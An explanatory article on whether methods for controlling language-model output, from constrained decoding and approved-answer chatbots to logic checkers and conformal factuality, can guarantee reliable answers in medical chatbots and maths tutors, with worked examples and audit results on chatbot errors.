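# Can controlling generative models guarantee reliability in medical chatbots and other high-stakes uses?

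## What control, reliability and a guarantee mean

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine. Developers can push a model's output towards a wanted property with many control methods, from written instructions to retraining. But a hospital or a school wants assurance that wrong information, missed emergencies and faulty explanations will be absent, or rarer than a stated rate. Researchers disagree about whether control methods can provide that assurance.

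### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish three-year-old. The model computes, for every token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for making this choice, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

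$$P(w_{1:T}\mid W_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_{1:t-1},W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the parent's question, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the length of the answer. Each factor in the product measures only how likely a continuation is, not whether it is true. A true continuation is often the likely one because the model learned from text that is mostly correct on the point in question.

The rule for picking each token affects how often a model gives a wrong answer. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors probable tokens, by dividing the model's raw scores by a number $t$ before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a chatbot is telling parents how many spoonfuls of medicine to give, and after "Give her" the right word, "one", has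 probability 0.9 and the wrong word, "two", has probability 0.1. At temperature $t$, the odds of 9 to 1 become $9^{1/t}$ to 1. At $t=0.5$ they are 81 to 1, and about 1.2% of parents read the wrong dose. At $t=2$ they are 3 to 1, and 25% of parents read the wrong dose.

The same question can get different answers because the software chooses its words partly at random. In practice, answers still vary when the temperature is set to 0, which amounts to greedy search and should end the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines (2025) gave a large open model the same request ("Tell me about Richard Feynman") 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

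The cause is rounding. Computer chips keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. How busy the server is therefore slightly affects the calculations behind each person's answer, and when two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model outputs. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the order never changed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten arithmetic was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

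Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model gives the wrong dose a probability of 0.6, greedy search will produce that dose every time. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) tested small medical models on questions about children's hormone disorders, asking each question ten times, and found that one model, Diabetica-7B, was strongly consistent in its wrong answers at a temperature of 0.3. Many small models aren't even consistent. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reported consistency of 50% to 80% for such models at low temperatures on multiple-choice tests of general and medical knowledge.

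### Ways of controlling the output

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents control as adding a condition $C$ to every factor of the product, so that the model draws each token from $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},C)$. The condition might be a topic, a tone, a required format or the absence of abuse. Researchers try to impose it with six families of methods.

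Prompting puts instructions, such as "Ask for the child's weight first", or worked examples into the text that the model reads before answering. Prompts are quick and easy to change, but Wang and colleagues note that minor changes in wording can affect performance a lot.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, such as a few thousand good answers by pharmacists. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities. Variants that need less computation leave nearly all of the weights unchanged. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) describes one of these, LoRA, as training only small matrices inserted into each layer. In learning from feedback, people or a second model score what the first model writes, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

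Constrained decoding acts at the moment of choice. Software checks each candidate token against a rule and sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero, so that a field for the dose can hold nothing but a number. Related methods only lean on the probabilities. Contrastive decoding, for instance, computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(z^{+}+\alpha(z^{+}-z^{-})\big)$$

where $z^{+}$ holds the scores from a model or prompt of the wanted kind, $z^{-}$ those from an unwanted or weaker kind, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. An unwanted token becomes less likely under this formula and remains possible.

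Activation steering changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. Inference-time intervention, for example, shifts the activations of a small set of the model's internal components in directions meant to make answers more truthful. Wang and colleagues list limited generalisation as one of its weaknesses.

Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as a children's formulary, and gives the model the matching passages along with the question. The model still writes its answer token by token, and it can misread or ignore the passages. Output filters check the finished answer against a list of forbidden phrases or with a second model, and can then block it, replace it or pass the question to a person. They stop only the bad answers they detect. Abstention means declining to answer, or handing over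 to a person, when confidence is too low.

All six need a readout, the measurement that decides whether an output has the wanted property. A formula based on sentence and word length is enough to measure reading difficulty, but checking a dose requires somebody to know the correct one. Liang and colleagues describe control as "orthogonal" to a model's knowledge, and they say that controlling sentiment does not require the model to put factual accuracy first. A developer could make the answer to the parent warmer, shorter and easier to read, show on a readout that each change had worked, and leave a wrong dose unchanged.

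### Reliability, and three kinds of assurance

Reliability means correct performance at a stated rate, for stated users, under stated conditions. An example of a reliability claim is "This version of the chatbot gives a dose within the formulary's range in at least 999 of 1,000 questions about paracetamol, as parents of children over one year type them on their phones." That claim could turn out to be false, and it needs new evidence if the questions come from pharmacists instead or the company replaces the model. "The chatbot is 99% accurate" is not a reliability claim because it leaves out the users and the conditions.

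A mathematics tutor, here a chatbot that checks a pupil's written working, has to find the steps that do not follow without objecting to those that do. Measuring its reliability also takes at least two rates, one for missed errors and one for objections to correct steps, because a tutor that objected to every line would never miss an error.

Assurance that a system reaches such a rate comes in three kinds.

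A *guarantee by construction* is assurance that every output satisfies a stated rule because the system cannot produce an output that breaks it. For example, if constrained decoding limits the dose field to figures from an approved table, neither the prompt nor random sampling can lead to a figure from outside the table. The guarantee covers only that rule, so the system could still give an adult the dose listed for a ten-year-old.

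A *statistical guarantee* is a proven bound on the probability of error that holds under stated assumptions about the data. The best-known way to get one is conformal prediction, which uses labelled past cases to set a threshold. The guarantee might be that at most 1 in 100 answers will be wrong on average, provided that new questions come from the same source as the past cases. The parent still can't be certain that her own answer is right, and the assumption could fail in a winter when the questions are unusual.

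*Measured reliability* is an error rate observed in tests or use, with its margin of uncertainty. Suppose examiners check 1,000 answers about doses and find 6 wrong. The observed rate is 0.6%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%. This is useful evidence about similar questions, but it proves nothing beyond the sample, and how far it applies to other questions is a matter of judgement.

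People often say "guaranteed" for all three, which causes confusion. For example, a vendor may guarantee the format of an answer by construction, and a buyer may take this to mean that the medical content is correct.

### What can go wrong

The parent and the pupil can meet six kinds of failure.

The simplest is a *false fact*, such as the wrong number of spoonfuls. The eClinicalMedicine editorial cites a study of four major chatbots whose unsafe answers included a recommendation that infants drink water. An *invented reference* is a source that does not exist, such as a dosing leaflet that no health service issued. Both are hallucinations, statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by its sources. Models still invent references after several generations. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*,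 between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

An *omitted warning* is harder to spot, because every sentence in the answer may be true. For example, a chatbot may give the right dose of paracetamol without mentioning that a cold remedy may also contain it. The four-chatbot study found answers about miscarriage that left out emergency precautions. *The readability and quality paradox*, on parents' questions about chest pain in children, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT-4 left out important information about Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in young children.

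In a *missed emergency*, the parent adds that the child has a stiff neck and a rash that does not fade under pressure, both possible signs of meningitis, but the chatbot keeps discussing how many spoonfuls to give. Clinicians use "undertriage" for advice less urgent than the patient's condition requires. The editorial's closest example is a chatbot that said heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history.

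A chatbot gives *contradictory answers* when, for example, two parents ask it the same question and it tells one "one spoonful" and the other "two". It can also contradict itself by answering a question once and refusing it another time. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* asked each question three times in identical words, and Google's Gemini sometimes refused once, twice or all three times.

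The tutor's typical failure is the *invalid reasoning step*. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. A tutor that checks only final answers will praise the method. The pupil then crosses out the twos in 12/24 and gets 1/4 again, although the answer is 1/2. A chatbot can also make this kind of error itself while explaining a solution, and a pupil who needs the explanation will find it hard to notice.

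### How often chatbots fail

The most widely reported recent count of problematic chatbot answers comes from an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers against criteria fixed beforehand. An answer counted as problematic if a lay person who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with ineffective treatment or come to harm.

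Raters judged 49.6% of the chatbots' answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so. The chatbots refused only two questions and otherwise answered confidently, with few caveats. When asked for scientific references, they produced lists with a median completeness of 40%, and no list was fully accurate.

Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science at Tübingen, reports in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* that 32% of answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. Closed questions asked the chatbot to choose among set responses, and open ones typically asked for a list. The parent's question about a dose is closer to the closed kind, while "What should I do about her fever?" is open.

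Two features of the audit limit what its headline figure of 49.6% can support. Tiller and colleagues wrote the prompts to push the models towards misinformation, and BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they acknowledge this may have overstated how common problematic content is. They also ran the test in February 2025, on versions that the companies have since replaced. Eickhoff adds that these were the free versions, but he thinks the conditions still resemble ordinary use, since most people use free versions and few word their health questions carefully. This seems a fair reason to take the failures seriously, but not to treat 49.6% as the rate at which parents get bad advice.

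(The same press release says that 58% of Grok's answers were *highly* problematic. Eickhoff gives 58% as the share of Grok's own 50 answers that were problematic to any degree, and he is almost certainly right: 29 highly problematic answers from Grok alone would be more than half of the 49 in the whole audit, a far bigger excess than the modest one in the paper's abstract.)

Other tests found very different error rates. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers to questions about a wrist injury, none of them potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. That is encouraging for the newer models, but with only eleven answers per chatbot, their true error rate could still be one in five. In *Patient Education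 in Bariatric Surgery*, on weight-loss operations, raters marked 5.36% of chatbot answers and 17.34% of human experts' answers as incorrect. The scoring also penalised missing information, which may count against people who write briefly. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers to real questions about medicines. Physicians wrote a median of 77 words and ChatGPT 186, and both made errors, but the physicians did better.

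These failures do happen, and how often depends heavily on the questions, the model and the scoring. There are five competing positions on what would count as enough assurance for the parent and the pupil.

1. Supporters of guarantees by construction want systems that can emit only outputs that pass a formal rule or checker, so that the errors the rule covers cannot occur.
2. Supporters of statistical guarantees accept that some answers will be wrong and want a proven ceiling on how often, with the system abstaining where it cannot keep to the ceiling.
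3. Sceptics argue that no method can guarantee correct answers from a general-purpose language model on every question, and that mathematical results show why.
4. Advocates of measured reliability think proof is the wrong demand, and would judge chatbots as regulators judge medicines and diagnostic tests, by error rates observed in good trials and in use.
5. Advocates of supervised systems would assure the whole arrangement of model, clinician or teacher, checks and escalation, because that arrangement is what helps or harms people.

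## The case for making wrong outputs impossible by construction

Most control methods only make a bad output less likely. With ChatGPT's 230 million health users a week, an error with a probability of one in a million would reach about 230 people weekly, even if each user asked only one question. Supporters of guarantees by construction want to remove the remaining risk wherever a developer can write a rule for acceptable answers. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on how a user words a question or whether a tester thought of it. A pharmacist can also read the rule and correct it before any patient uses the system, which nobody can do with a model's billions of weights.

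Developers have built such systems by restricting which tokens the model can choose, by limiting a chatbot to answers that clinicians have already approved, and by checking finished answers against a policy written in logic.

### Restricting the choice of tokens

Constrained decoding needs a rule that software can check mechanically, such as a list of phrases, a range of numbers or a grammar (a precise description of which strings are well formed). Developers use it most often for JSON, a format with named fields that other programs can read. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted string. After setting the others to zero, it scales up what remains so that the probabilities add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the result as

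$$q(z_t\mid h_t)=\frac{\pi(z_t\mid h_t)\,\mathbb{1}[z_t\in A(h_t)]}{\alpha(h_t)},\qquad \alpha(h_t)=\sum_{a\in A(h_t)}\pi(a\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the question plus the text so far, $\pi$ is the model's own probability, and $A(h_t)$ is the set of permitted next tokens. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 otherwise. The denominator $\alpha(h_t)$, which Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass, is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens.

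*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives an exact test for which tokens are allowed next. A token is allowed if at least one continuation after it would complete a permitted string, and the end-of-text marker is allowed only when the text is already a complete permitted string.

Suppose a dose field accepts any whole number of milligrams from 120 to 180, and each digit is one token. The first digit has to be 1. For the second, the model gives 5 a probability of 0.4, and gives 2, 8 and 9 a probability of 0.2 each. The software removes the 9, because no permitted number starts with 19. The remaining probabilities add up to a feasible mass of 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 raises the probability of 5 to 0.5 and those of 2 and 8 to 0.25 each. If the software then draws the 8, the third digit has to be 0. The number can't end at "18", because 18 is outside the range.

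*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every output that reaches the end marker follows the rule. The proof doesn't guarantee that an output will reach the end marker, and an answer that hits a length limit stops before it is finished. This may partly explain why constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, rather than 100%, in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026). *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the output's meaning is correct.

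Masking can also reverse the model's preference between two permitted answers. Suppose an advice field permits only "see a pharmacist" and "call an ambulance". The model starts with "see" 80% of the time and "call" 20% of the time. After "see a", it writes "doctor" 95% of the time and "pharmacist" 5% of the time. After "call", it writes "an ambulance" 90% of the time. Without the mask, 18% of answers would be "call an ambulance" and 4% would be "see a pharmacist". With the mask, the model still starts with "see" 80% of the time, but "pharmacist" is then the only word it can use to finish. So 80% of answers are "see a pharmacist", although the unmasked model was more than four times as likely to write "call an ambulance". Masking produced this confident bad advice because the developer had mistakenly left "see a doctor" off the list.

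Researchers have tried to fix this by sampling whole answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Lee and colleagues note that doing so exactly is computationally intractable, so the available methods approximate it.

### A correct rule with a wrong weight

Many paediatric references give a single dose of paracetamol as 10 to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a child who weighs 12 kg may have 120 to 180 mg. A developer can have ordinary software compute that range from the child's weight and constrain the dose field to it.

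But the software needs the child's weight, and in a chat the model has to read it from a sentence. If the model reads "12 kilos" as 21, the rule permits 210 to 315 mg. Even the lowest of these doses is above the 180 mg she may have, and the highest is about 26 mg per kg, 75% more than the upper limit. The mask now blocks every correct dose, including any that an unconstrained model might have given by luck after the same misreading.

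Supporters can reasonably reply that the rule reduces the question "Is this whole answer right?" to "Is this number right?", which a parent can answer. The chatbot can ask her to type in the weight and confirm it, and can reject weights that are implausible for the child's age. For example, 21 kg is ordinary for a six-year-old but very heavy for a three-year-old. A smaller error, such as typing 14 kg instead of 12 kg, would pass that check and permit up to 210 mg. The checks therefore limit the size of the error without ruling it out, and the developer can work out that limit in advance.

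### Limiting a chatbot to approved answers

In a stricter design, the model doesn't write to patients. Clinicians write or approve a set of answers, and the software only chooses among them. Bot MD's *Peace Of Mind for Healthcare*, a marketing page for a chatbot of this kind that the company sells to hospitals, promises "No Hallucinations, Ever" on this basis. When the software's confidence is low, the chatbot gives no answer and suggests asking a person or checking an outside source.

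This rules out invented doses and references, provided that the approved answers contain none. The remaining risk is that the software matches a question to the wrong answer. Suppose a parent writes, "She's had four spoonfuls since lunch, how much can she have now?" If the software returns the standard dosing answer instead of the one about overdoses, the parent reads accurate, pharmacist-approved text and gives a fifth spoonful. Bot MD's further promise that patients will receive "only accurate and reliable information" therefore depends on how often such mismatches occur, which has to be measured.

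*Minimizing Chat-Bot Risks in Telemedical Applications* (Stock, Gerdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that combines predefined answers with a language model, for patients with neurodegenerative diseases. A language model first matches each message to a use case from a list. Questions about diagnosis or medication get predefined answers based on clinical guidelines, while a language model handles small talk, scheduling and the recording of symptoms. The model summarises the symptoms it has identified, and the patient types "CONFIRM" before the system saves them for a physician. The team added that step after the model was inconsistent at detecting when a conversation had ended.

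Stock and colleagues' in-house tests showed better accuracy and compliance than a language model alone, but they give no error rates. They also report trouble with medical situations that the rules did not cover, and they list emergency detection as a future feature. A language model does the sorting, so if it classifies "my chest feels tight today" as small talk, the system will not use the predefined answers.

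A chatbot can lose this kind of protection after launch, as happened with Tessa, which the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people at risk of eating disorders. Psychologists had written Tessa's replies in advance, and a randomised trial of the scripted version had found that it reduced women's concern about weight and shape. In May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which can be dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within days. Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative question-and-answer feature in an upgrade the year before.

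The trial tested a scripted chatbot, but by 2023 a different system was running under the same name. A guarantee by construction covers only one version of the software, so a hospital that relies on it needs a contract that forbids unannounced changes and a way to detect them.

### Checking answers with logic

Approved answers work for common questions, but no hospital can write one for every combination of circumstances that its policies cover. Automated reasoning checks let a model write freely and then test whether its answer follows from the policy. Amazon Web Services sells a checker of this kind. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, whose intended uses include health care and finance. The worked example and test results that follow come from a revised version by An, Bayless and colleagues.

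A language model translates the written policy into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic. Experts can inspect, test and repair those rules before anyone uses them. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (what the user has said about her situation) and a conclusion (what the chatbot claims). A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks these against the rules. It labels the answer "valid" if the conclusion must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either. If the three translations differ in meaning, the system by default reports an ambiguity instead of a verdict.

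An and colleagues illustrate this with the admission fees of a park. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that he doesn't have enough for a low-season visit, which is true only if he pays entirely in cash. The low-season fee is $37.50. His 40% discount lowers it to $22.50, a $10 processing charge raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings it to $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of value, and using them caps his discount at 25%, which makes the fee $38.13 before tax. He can pay $15 of that with credits that cost him $9 and the rest in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver found both cases and did not classify the answer as valid. Two Claude models from 2025 approved it, with plausible but mistaken explanations.

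The solver is as reliable as arithmetic, but the translations are less reliable because language models make them. If a model wrongly translates the child's weight as 21 kg, a valid proof from that premise would approve a dose of 315 mg.

An and colleagues tested the system on questions about policy documents, running 563 examples three times each for 1,689 decisions. Their main result was 99.4% "soundness". In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but here the word means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. That share counts the many cases in which the system approved nothing, so a checker that rejected every answer would score 100%.

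The raw counts are more useful to a patient. The logic checker approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong (5.6%, or about 1 in 18). The 169 correct answers it approved were 14.9% of the 1,131 correct answers. A panel of three language-model judges that had to agree unanimously approved 396 answers, of which 30 were wrong (7.6%). The checker made a third as many wrong approvals, mostly because it approved far fewer answers. An and colleagues defend approving fewer answers for regulated businesses, where a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to staff. They define soundness over all decisions because their customers wanted to know how often any given request would be wrongly approved, which seems reasonable for an operator planning its workload. But a parent who sees the word "valid" next to a dose needs to know how often that label is wrong.

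Those tests used policies that nobody had checked after translation. In a small case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of expert revision raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0. That test included only 18 incorrect answers, so seeing no wrong approvals is still compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. The experts had also used some of the test questions while revising.

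The revision shows where translation goes wrong. The airline's policy began by saying that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions much later. The automatic translation turned that opening statement into an absolute rule, which contradicted the refund owed to passengers whom the airline had refused to board. Other passages had no single correct translation. For example, the policy did not make clear whether a passenger delayed by five hours could claim a refund after taking the flight anyway. An and colleagues also list numerical tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions as hard to translate without human help, and a children's formulary contains many of all three.

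Independent work finds the same difficulty. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English specifications into a logic of events over time. Its evaluation removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because the examples were too ambiguous or inconsistent to serve as a standard for correct answers. On two strictly filtered sets of the remaining data, the system scored 96.4% and 100%.

Two papers describe ways to catch some of these errors. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the requirements for medical-device software several times and treats disagreement between the translations as a sign of hidden ambiguity. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then check whether the two logical versions are equivalent.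 They describe equivalence as evidence of a faithful translation, but it can't be proof, because a model that misreads "unless" the same way each time can produce two equivalent versions that are both wrong.

### Whether format rules make answers worse

A rule may permit the correct answer and still make the model less likely to find it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally led to a larger decline. Researchers have since disagreed about what causes the decline and which models it affects.

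The losses can be severe in small models, which hospitals might prefer because they run on local computers and keep data private. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested models with fewer than 3 billion weights on simple reasoning tasks. Enforcing JSON, rather than just asking for it, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, a model had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share with the right contents from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted. A wrong dose could get through in the same way if the rule required only that the entry be a number.

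Reddy and colleagues blame the masking itself. A model about to write "The answer is 14" gives very little probability to an opening brace, so forcing the brace pushes the model into text unlike anything it would have produced. In their example, a model had to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and put only the answer into a JSON field. It wrote 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, an intermediate step. When it first wrote a free draft and then filled in the field with the draft in view, it gave the correct answer, 14. Drafting first raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%.

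Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss in accuracy comes from the instruction to use a format rather than from the masking. They kept the prompt the same and switched the masking on and off in six open models. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed it even with the masking off. On average, the instruction lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the masking lowered it by 1.6. The instruction caused little or no loss in three recent commercial models. But accuracy fell sharply in one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, when the software enforced XML, a format similar to JSON. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged.

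Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a required format lowers accuracy depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with a detailed JSON template (88.7%) as with free writing (89.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues had found no loss in the same Haiku model. The difference is probably due to Fan's template, which ran to 1,774 characters and required many fields. Many of Haiku's answers ran out of space before they were finished. Letting Haiku reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy.

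The latest reply defends masking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compare masked and unmasked answers that have the same prompt, the same expected format and the same reasoning $R$ behind them. If the correct answer $Y^*$ satisfies the rule, then

$$P_C(Y^*\mid x,R)=\frac{P(Y^*\mid x,R)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*\mid x,R)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $P_C$ is the probability under masking, and each $Z_t$ is the feasible mass at one step along the correct answer. No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so dividing by them can't make the correct answer less likely. Their tests on open models agreed. Limiting the answer field to plausible values, such as exactly four letters for a four-letter puzzle, helped more than enforcing JSON did, by up to 17.4%.

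This is a convincing defence of masks that apply after the reasoning is finished. It assumes that the rule permits the correct answer, which is false when the software has computed the dose range from a misread weight. The proof also doesn't limit how much more likely wrong answers become. In the ambulance example, masking raises the probability of "call an ambulance" from 18% to 20%, as the theorem requires, but raises "see a pharmacist" from 4% to 80%. Before masking, 78% of the outputs broke the rule, and software could have caught them and passed the parent to a nurse. The same shift occurred on real tasks with Ray's small models, where valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

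A developer can avoid most of this by letting the model reason in free text, constraining only the final fields, and including "refer to a person" among the permitted values so that the mask never leaves the model with only bad answers.

### Which tasks fit rules

This approach suits tasks where experts can state a rule for what counts as correct, and where the facts needed to apply that rule are in a form that someone can check.

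| Task | Rule that software can enforce | What the rule takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a paracetamol dose | The dose lies in the range for the child's weight, and enough hours have passed since the last one | The weight, the strength of the syrup and the time of the last dose |
| Warning about other medicines | Every dosing answer ends with the same approved warning | That the parent reads it and checks the cold remedy |
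| Citing sources | Every reference comes from a list that a librarian maintains | That the source supports the sentence |
| Spotting an emergency | Any "yes" on a fixed checklist of danger signs brings up the emergency message | The parent's answers and the completeness of the checklist |
| Checking algebra | Each line follows from the one before by a permitted operation | The transcription of the pupil's working |

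Mathematics is the most promising subject for a tutor of this kind because its rules are already exact, but the developer still has to choose the right rule to check. Suppose a pupil goes from 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A checker that only compares the values of successive lines will accept this step, since the fractions are equal. A checker that requires the pupil to name the operation will reject it, because its list of valid operations allows dividing top and bottom by 16 but not crossing out matching digits. If the pupil explains her method in a sentence or photographs her handwriting, a model first has to translate it into a form the checker can read, and may turn her mistake into a valid step.

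Many important questions fall outside guarantees by construction. No one can list every true and sufficient answer to "What should I do about her fever?", and no rule settles whether "she's a bit floppy and not herself" counts as a danger sign, or whether a pupil will understand an explanation. The guarantee also doesn't cover a chatbot that retrieves approved passages and then summarises them in its own words. Sceptics argue that mathematical results rule out any guarantee of correctness for such open questions. Supporters of guarantees by construction would limit the chatbot to tasks that have rules and send everything else to a nurse or a teacher.

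## The case for a statistical guarantee

A paediatrician who reads an answer to "What should I do about her fever?" can usually pick out the false statements in it, even though no rule separates good answers from bad ones. Supporters of statistical guarantees therefore have experts label a sample of past answers. From these labels, they derive a proven upper limit, such as 10%, on the average share of future answers that contain a false statement.

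The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, so a hospital can apply the method to a commercial chatbot without access to its weights.

### From labelled answers to a threshold

The best-known method for free text is conformal factuality, which *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) derived from conformal prediction. It relies on vaguer answers being harder to get wrong. For example, "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" can be false in more ways than "Abraham Lincoln was born in the United States". Conformal factuality makes answers vaguer by deleting their least trustworthy statements.

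A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim then gets a score for how far to trust it. To compute the score that worked best in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the model answers the same question five more times. The score is the number of new answers that contain the claim, and the model's stated confidence breaks ties. The idea is that made-up claims tend to change from one answer to the next, so a claim that recurs is more likely to be true.

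Suppose the chatbot's answer about the fever contains four claims. In the scores below, the whole number counts repetitions and the decimal breaks ties.

| Claim | Score | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| Offer her plenty to drink | 4.9 | True |
| Paracetamol can make her more comfortable | 4.6 | True |
| A cold bath is a good way to bring the fever down | 3.1 | False |
| A rash that does not fade under pressure needs urgent help | 1.8 | True |

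To calibrate the system, experts label every claim in $n$ past answers. For each answer, the developer records the highest score that a false claim received. The record for this answer is 3.1, because deleting everything that scores 3.1 or less would remove all its false claims. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible record. The developer then sorts the records from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

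$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the hospital will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Mohri and Hashimoto describe the same number as the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil/n$ quantile of the records.

With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.10$, the threshold is the 90th smallest record. If that record is 3.4, the software deletes every claim that scores 3.4 or less from each later answer, and a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text. If a new parent got the answer in the table, she would read that her daughter should drink and that paracetamol may help. The filter would remove the bad advice about cold baths, but also the warning about the rash.

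### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 99 past cases and the new one come from the same source, so that their order carries no information. Imagine writing the record for each of the 100 answers on a card and shuffling the cards. The new answer's card is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. In that case even its highest-scoring false claim is no higher than the threshold, and the software deletes all its false claims. In symbols,

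$$P(r_{n+1}\le \hat q)=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $r_{n+1}$ is the new answer's record, $\hat q$ is the threshold, and no two records are equal.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the scores are. If the developer scored claims at random, the bound would still hold, but the software would have to delete many more true claims to achieve it.

The number of labelled answers limits how low the target can go. For $\alpha=0.001$ and $n=99$, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 records, which doesn't exist, so the software would have to delete everything. A target of 0.001 needs at least 999 labelled answers, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest record. If the model confidently repeated a false claim in one of those answers, that claim alone would set a threshold that few true claims could pass.

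A looser target leaves many errors. At $\alpha=0.10$, a million answers may include 100,000 with a false claim, and the guarantee doesn't identify them.

The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but a real hospital has only one. If 100 hospitals each labelled their own 99 answers, about six would by chance get a threshold that let false claims into more than 15% of answers. Mohri and Hashimoto saw similar variation when they repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of answers without false claims had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 answers. Labelling more answers reduces the variation.

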